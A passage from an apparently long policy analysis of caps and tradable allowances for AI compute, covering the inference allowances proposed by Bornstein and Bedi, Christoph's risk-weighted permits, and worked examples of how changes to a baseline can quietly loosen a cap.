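An international cap would raise the same questions between governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives October 2025 figures for three groups of countries. The table compares grandfathering based on those figures with a division by population, using populations of roughly 340 million for the United States, 1,410 million for China and 445 million for the other six members of the G7.

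| | H100-equivalents | Share by existing compute | Share by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 78% | 15% |
| China | 231,000 | 17% | 64% |
| Rest of the G7 | 79,000 | 6% | 20% |

The data must leave out a large part of the world's chips, because the American total is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone two months later. The shares may be more accurate than the totals, but a treaty could not be based on them. Each government would have a reason to favour whichever dataset gave it the largest share.

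*Plan A by AI 2040* predicts a similar dispute over robots, which the scenario also caps. China has more robots than the United States, so the reviewer thinks Washington would object to caps based on existing numbers, while a limit per person would reduce China's lead. For compute, caps based on existing amounts would favour the United States, and a limit per person would reduce its lead. Each country could perhaps accept an unfavourable rule for robots or compute in return for a favourable rule for the other.

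Each country's starting figure would affect its cap in every later year. The review quotes a plan to let each country's production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year, which would give the United States a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If every country's cap grew at the same rate and one country began with a fifth of America's compute, its cap would still be a fifth of America's in 2032. A country that inflated its starting figure by 10 per cent would have a cap 10 per cent too high every year. Frontier compute already grows about fourfold a year, so such a cap would do little until AI-run factories started to speed up production.

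### Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of their scheme because they think a cap on all AI development would be unrealistic and damage research. Inference alone is a large target. They estimate that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day, which takes close to 10^27 FLOP a year, about as much as training a leading model. A cap on inference could also affect safety, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the capabilities of AI systems increasingly depend on the computing power used to run them.

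The regulator would give allowances for free to every company whose use exceeds some threshold. Bornstein and Bedi fear "AI leakage", the equivalent of carbon leakage, if companies had to pay. The formula is the one for emissions benchmarks:

A = O × B × C

where O is the FLOP the company has recently used on inference, B is a benchmark for the energy needed per FLOP, and C is the assistance factor. If the company itself needs E units of energy per FLOP, its allowances let it perform

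F = A / E = O × C × B/E

operations. With C = 1, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark may perform as many operations as it did before. One that needs 10 per cent less energy may perform 11 per cent more.

As in China's carbon market, the formula doesn't limit total allowances. If the industry's compute use doubles, and the benchmark and companies' energy needs per operation both fall by 30 per cent, the new allowances cover twice as many operations. Bornstein and Bedi expect the falling benchmark to reduce the number of operations, but it only tracks the energy used per operation. To turn the scheme into a cap, the regulator would need a separate fixed total and a correction factor like the EU's.

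The formula also rewards efficient hardware more than efficient software. Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, which designed models that need far fewer operations per answer. Under their scheme, a company that halved its operations per answer could at first sell half its allowances. But they suggest basing O on something like a two-year average, so the company's allocation would also fall by half once the average caught up. A company that only bought newer chips would keep its advantage until the benchmark caught up. Large companies can usually afford new chips sooner, and a start-up below the size threshold would have no allowances to sell.

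### When every company wants to sell

The paper includes a proof that companies use less compute under the scheme. It assumes that a company using x units of compute suffers a loss of 1/x^k from its model's errors, where k measures how quickly more compute reduces them, and pays a for each unit. The company chooses x to make the sum of the two as small as possible, which gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

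With allowances, each unit the company uses is one that it could have sold at the price b. The cost of using it is therefore a + b, and the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, use is 10 without the scheme. At an allowance price of 0.01, it falls by 29 per cent to 7.07.

The mathematics is correct, but Bornstein and Bedi assume the price. In their figures b is either 0.01 or the square root of a. In a real market the price depends on how many allowances exist. If all companies are identical and each receives F allowances, none can sell unless another buys, so each must end up using exactly F. Putting x = F into the formula gives the price

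b = k/F^(k+1) − a

or zero if the result is negative. The table applies this with k = 1 and a = 0.01. The last column adds the loss from errors to the cost of computing, so a lower figure is better for the company.

| Allowances per company | Price | Use per company | Loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | – | 10 | 0.200 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.0056 | 8 | 0.205 |
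| 7.07 | 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.212 |

An allocation of 10 therefore changes nothing, like an emissions cap set at the business-as-usual level. The reduction comes from the limited supply of allowances, which is not part of the proof.

This also undermines the claim that the scheme can make companies better off. With 10 allowances and an assumed price of 0.01, each company would use 7.07, sell 2.93 and reduce its total from 0.200 to 0.183, but they can't all sell because there would be no buyers. Some companies can still gain at others' expense. If one receives 12 allowances and another 4, the price is again 0.0056 and both use 8, with the first selling 4 to the second. The first company's total falls to 0.1825, while the second's rises to 0.2275.

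The model also treats each company's allocation as fixed, whereas the proposed formula raises it when the company uses more. A company at the benchmark would earn back one later allowance for each one it used. If outside trade held the price at 0.01, a discount factor of 0.95 would make the net price of using an allowance only 0.0005, and use would fall to 9.76 instead of 7.07. A company 10 per cent more efficient than the benchmark would earn back 1.11 allowances for each one used. These would be worth more than the one it gave up, so it would profit from computing more. A fixed total would prevent the industry as a whole from expanding in this way.

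### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph's tradable permits for high-stakes training runs start from a fixed total. Unusually, a multiplier informed by independent evaluations sets how many permits a developer needs for each unit of compute. A developer with strong safeguards might need 0.8 permits per unit, while one with weak safeguards might need 1.6.

The multiplier gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety. If a training run takes 100 million H100-hours and a permit costs $1, reducing the multiplier from 1.0 to 0.8 saves $20 million, so a developer would spend up to that amount to achieve the reduction. The multiplier also makes trade less dangerous. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 gives up 100 units of compute when it sells 80 permits, but a careless buyer with a multiplier of 1.6 can use those permits for only 50 units. Christoph would spend some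 of the auction revenue on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them, which might give poorer countries a reason to take part.

The fixed number of permits does not fix the amount of compute, however. The limit is

total compute = permits / average multiplier

where the average gives more weight to developers that use more compute. If the average falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the same permits allow 25 per cent more compute.

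This may be acceptable if the developers have become safer. When each unit of compute carries 20 per cent less risk, 25 per cent more compute leaves total risk unchanged. If the risk per unit has fallen by only 10 per cent, total risk rises by 12.5 per cent, and if the safeguards are documented but don't reduce risk, it rises by the full 25 per cent. These figures assume that risk grows in proportion to compute. If it depends on the most powerful model, a low multiplier could let a developer with a good rating train a much larger one.

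Lenient ratings are a serious danger because hardly anyone in the market would object to them. When a regulator divides a fixed total of allowances based on past emissions, companies have some reason to challenge their competitors' inflated claims. But with risk weights, a lenient rating for one developer reduces its demand for permits, which makes them cheaper for its competitors too. The government would lose revenue if it auctions permits, and so would anyone with spare permits to sell. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees would also have a reason to be lenient.

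Christoph compares the scheme with bank regulation, in which a bank needs less capital for assets with lower risk weights, and accepts that both encourage gaming. He thinks imperfect pricing still works better than none. One weakness of the comparison is that banks have long records of loan defaults, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much a safeguard reduces their likelihood.

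Timing is also awkward, because a developer needs its permits before it trains a model, when there is nothing yet to evaluate. The regulator would have to judge the developer's earlier models and its plans instead. If the finished model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the regulator could demand more permits, but the compute would already have been used.

A regulator could rescale the multipliers so that they average 1, which would keep the reward for safety without letting total compute grow. Two developers that use equal amounts of compute and have ratings of 0.6 and 1.0 would then have multipliers of 0.75 and 1.25, so the safer one would still need fewer permits. A simpler option is a second limit on unweighted compute, which would cap the total even if every rating were too favorable.

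### Six ways to change a compute baseline

Risk weights are one of several definitions that a government could revise after a compute scheme had started.

| What changes | A reason that may be sound | How the change can loosen the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Base period | The first records were incomplete | Use has grown since, so a later period gives a higher baseline |
| Chip conversion ratio | A chip's rated speed overstates its useful work | Newer chips can run for longer on each allowance |
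| Numerical precision | Developers now train with shorter numbers | Counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one doubles the 8-bit operations allowed |
| Workload category | Some activity turns out not to improve capabilities | Developers move research into the uncounted category |
| Exemption | Small companies cannot afford audits | Large companies split their work into exempt pieces |
| Risk weight | Safeguards have improved | Evaluators give credit for safeguards that do not work |

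Dean and Larsen worry that staff under pressure to meet a limit would gradually classify more research as something else, or use other companies' computers, without anyone lying or setting out to cheat. They recommend that companies state in their disclosures that they are doing neither.

An American export rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to ChinaTalk, it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The exemption reduces paperwork for many ordinary sales, but it also gives companies a reason to dispute where a buyer is headquartered. If an allowance scheme had a similar exemption, a company might reorganise itself to qualify.

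### How a 30 per cent cut becomes a 4 per cent cut

This example combines three of these changes. In the base year, an industry's capabilities work used 40 million hours on older chips and 24 million on newer ones. Each older chip counts as one H100-equivalent and each newer chip as 2.5. The baseline is therefore 40 + 24 × 2.5 = 100 million H100-hours, and a 30 per cent cut gives a cap of 70 million allowances. By the time the scheme starts, developers have replaced all their older chips, so the cap allows 70/2.5 = 28 million hours on newer chips.

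The regulator then decides that a newer chip does only as much useful work as two H100s. It applies the new ratio to the baseline too, which falls to 88 million, and the cap falls to 61.6 million. Developers can still run newer chips for 10 per cent longer than before, or 30.8 million hours, because each hour now needs only 2 allowances. The baseline fell proportionally less than the allowances needed per hour because the base-year fleet included many older chips, which the new ratio did not affect. The current fleet has no older chips, so it gets the full benefit of the change.

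Next, the regulator exempts the production of synthetic training data, which takes 4 million hours a year on newer chips, but leaves that work in the baseline. Finally, it introduces risk weights with an average multiplier of 0.9.

| Rules in force | Allowances issued (million) | Hours allowed on newer chips (million) | Real cut if a newer chip equals 2.5 H100s | Real cut if it equals 2 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
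| Original | 70 | 28 | 30% | 36% |
| New conversion ratio | 61.6 | 30.8 | 23% | 30% |
| Synthetic data exempt | 61.6 | 34.8 | 13% | 21% |
| Average risk weight of 0.9 | 61.6 | 38.2 | 4% | 13% |

The official cut stays at 30 per cent throughout, and the number of allowances has fallen. But if the old ratio was right, the actual cut is close to zero.

The last two columns show why a correction can be hard to tell from a loosening. If a newer chip really equals two H100s, the original cap was cutting compute by 36 per cent, and the new ratio restores the intended 30 per cent. The regulator could settle this by timing both chips on the same set of real training jobs. It should also be as ready to raise a ratio when better software makes a chip faster as to lower one.

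The exemption is easier to judge, because if synthetic data does not belong under the cap, it does not belong in the baseline either. Assuming the new ratio is right, removing it from both would give a baseline of 80 million and a cap of 56 million. With the exempt 8 million added back, the real cut would be 27 per cent instead of 21. The remaining loss results from the exemption itself, since developers no longer have to reduce that work and may well expand it. The extra compute allowed by the risk weights is justified only to the extent that the safeguards have made each unit of compute less dangerous.

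### Which safeguards would work for compute

Writing an absolute number into law protects a carbon cap quite well, because the size of a tonne doesn't change. It would protect a compute cap much less, since the permitted compute can rise even as the number of allowances falls, as it did in the example. The law would also have to contain the chip ratios, the list of counted activities and the range of possible risk weights, or at least the procedure for changing them. Even then, better algorithms would let developers achieve more with each allowance.

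Reporting results under both the old and new definitions should be easier for compute than for emissions, at least when a ratio changes. If companies log each job's chip type and hours, as Dean and Larsen propose, a computer can quickly recalculate the total with the old ratio. A change of category takes more work, because someone must recheck what each job was for. The records may also be incomplete, because companies promise some customers not to keep transcripts.

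Those comparisons are reliable only if the logs are. Lifland argues that companies could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored compute. Carefully guarded definitions will not protect the cap if the regulator misses a data centre. Independent advisers would therefore need access to confidential records of how companies use their chips, which companies will be more reluctant to share than their fuel bills.

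Cancelling surplus allowances works less well for compute than for carbon. If a carbon regulator issues too many allowances one year, it can issue fewer later, and the total carbon in the atmosphere will be about the same. But a company that uses surplus compute allowances to train a dangerous model still has the model after the regulator tightens the cap. A government should therefore check a proposed baseline change before it takes effect, and perhaps delay the use of any extra allowances until outside experts have reviewed it.

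A price ceiling could be dangerous because the price of a compute allowance would probably rise fastest when developers were close to a breakthrough. A government that had promised to sell extra allowances at a fixed price would then have to let them use more compute. This would do little harm in a scheme meant only to save energy. A price floor doesn't carry this risk in either kind of scheme.

Adding up all the allowances until the cap reaches zero is also less informative for compute, because a compute cap may never be meant to reach zero. A government could instead publish two figures before and after each change: the largest training run the rules allow, and the date by which developers could reach a given level of effective compute. Calculating the date requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, but the same estimate would be used before and after the change, so the difference between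 the two dates would still be useful.

Deciding the adjustment rule in advance would help with chip ratios. A law could require an independent laboratory to test each new chip before developers use it for research, and then fix the ratio for several years. Writing a rule in advance is harder for research methods that do not exist yet. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends building an update mechanism into any compute threshold, but the Carnegie Endowment warns that a regulator may struggle to use such a power well.

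### Limits on AI that have already changed

Governments and companies have revised several limits on AI, though none was a cap with tradable allowances. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with its own threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

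The EU's AI Act plans for change more deliberately. It lets the European Commission amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware, unless Parliament or the member states object. Cheaper computing brings more models over the threshold, so the Commission might raise it to keep the focus on the most advanced, but better algorithms make smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Observers can judge a change only if they know whether the threshold is meant to identify the leading models or those above some level of danger. An allowance scheme would likewise need to make its purpose clear.

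The American limits on chip exports came closer to dividing compute among countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which gave close allies almost free access to advanced chips and set strict caps for a second group of countries. The Trump administration later said it had rescinded the rule. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report, describes a draft replacement based on the size of each purchase. Foreign companies buying up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments. For purchases of 200,000 or more, officials were considering requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

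The draft would make the number of chips a country could buy depend partly on what it offered in return, whereas the earlier rule largely set that number by the country's group. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, said the draft could help to prevent smuggling to China but raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. A government that ran an international allowance scheme might also be tempted to trade a country's allocation for unrelated concessions.

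Companies have changed their own limits too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this change, since a pause by one company may only let a less careful one take the lead. But it makes the limit depend on what competitors do, and the company is most likely to relax the limit when the race is closest. A law that bound all the competitors would remove that reason for relaxing the limit, at least within one country.

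Because no one could trade these limits, no one held an asset that lost value when they changed. In a carbon market, companies with banked allowances have a reason to resist a looser cap. Tradable compute allowances might give their holders a similar reason, especially if developers had paid for them at auction. However, the largest holders would probably also be the largest users of compute, and many could gain more from being allowed to use more compute than they lost on their existing allowances.
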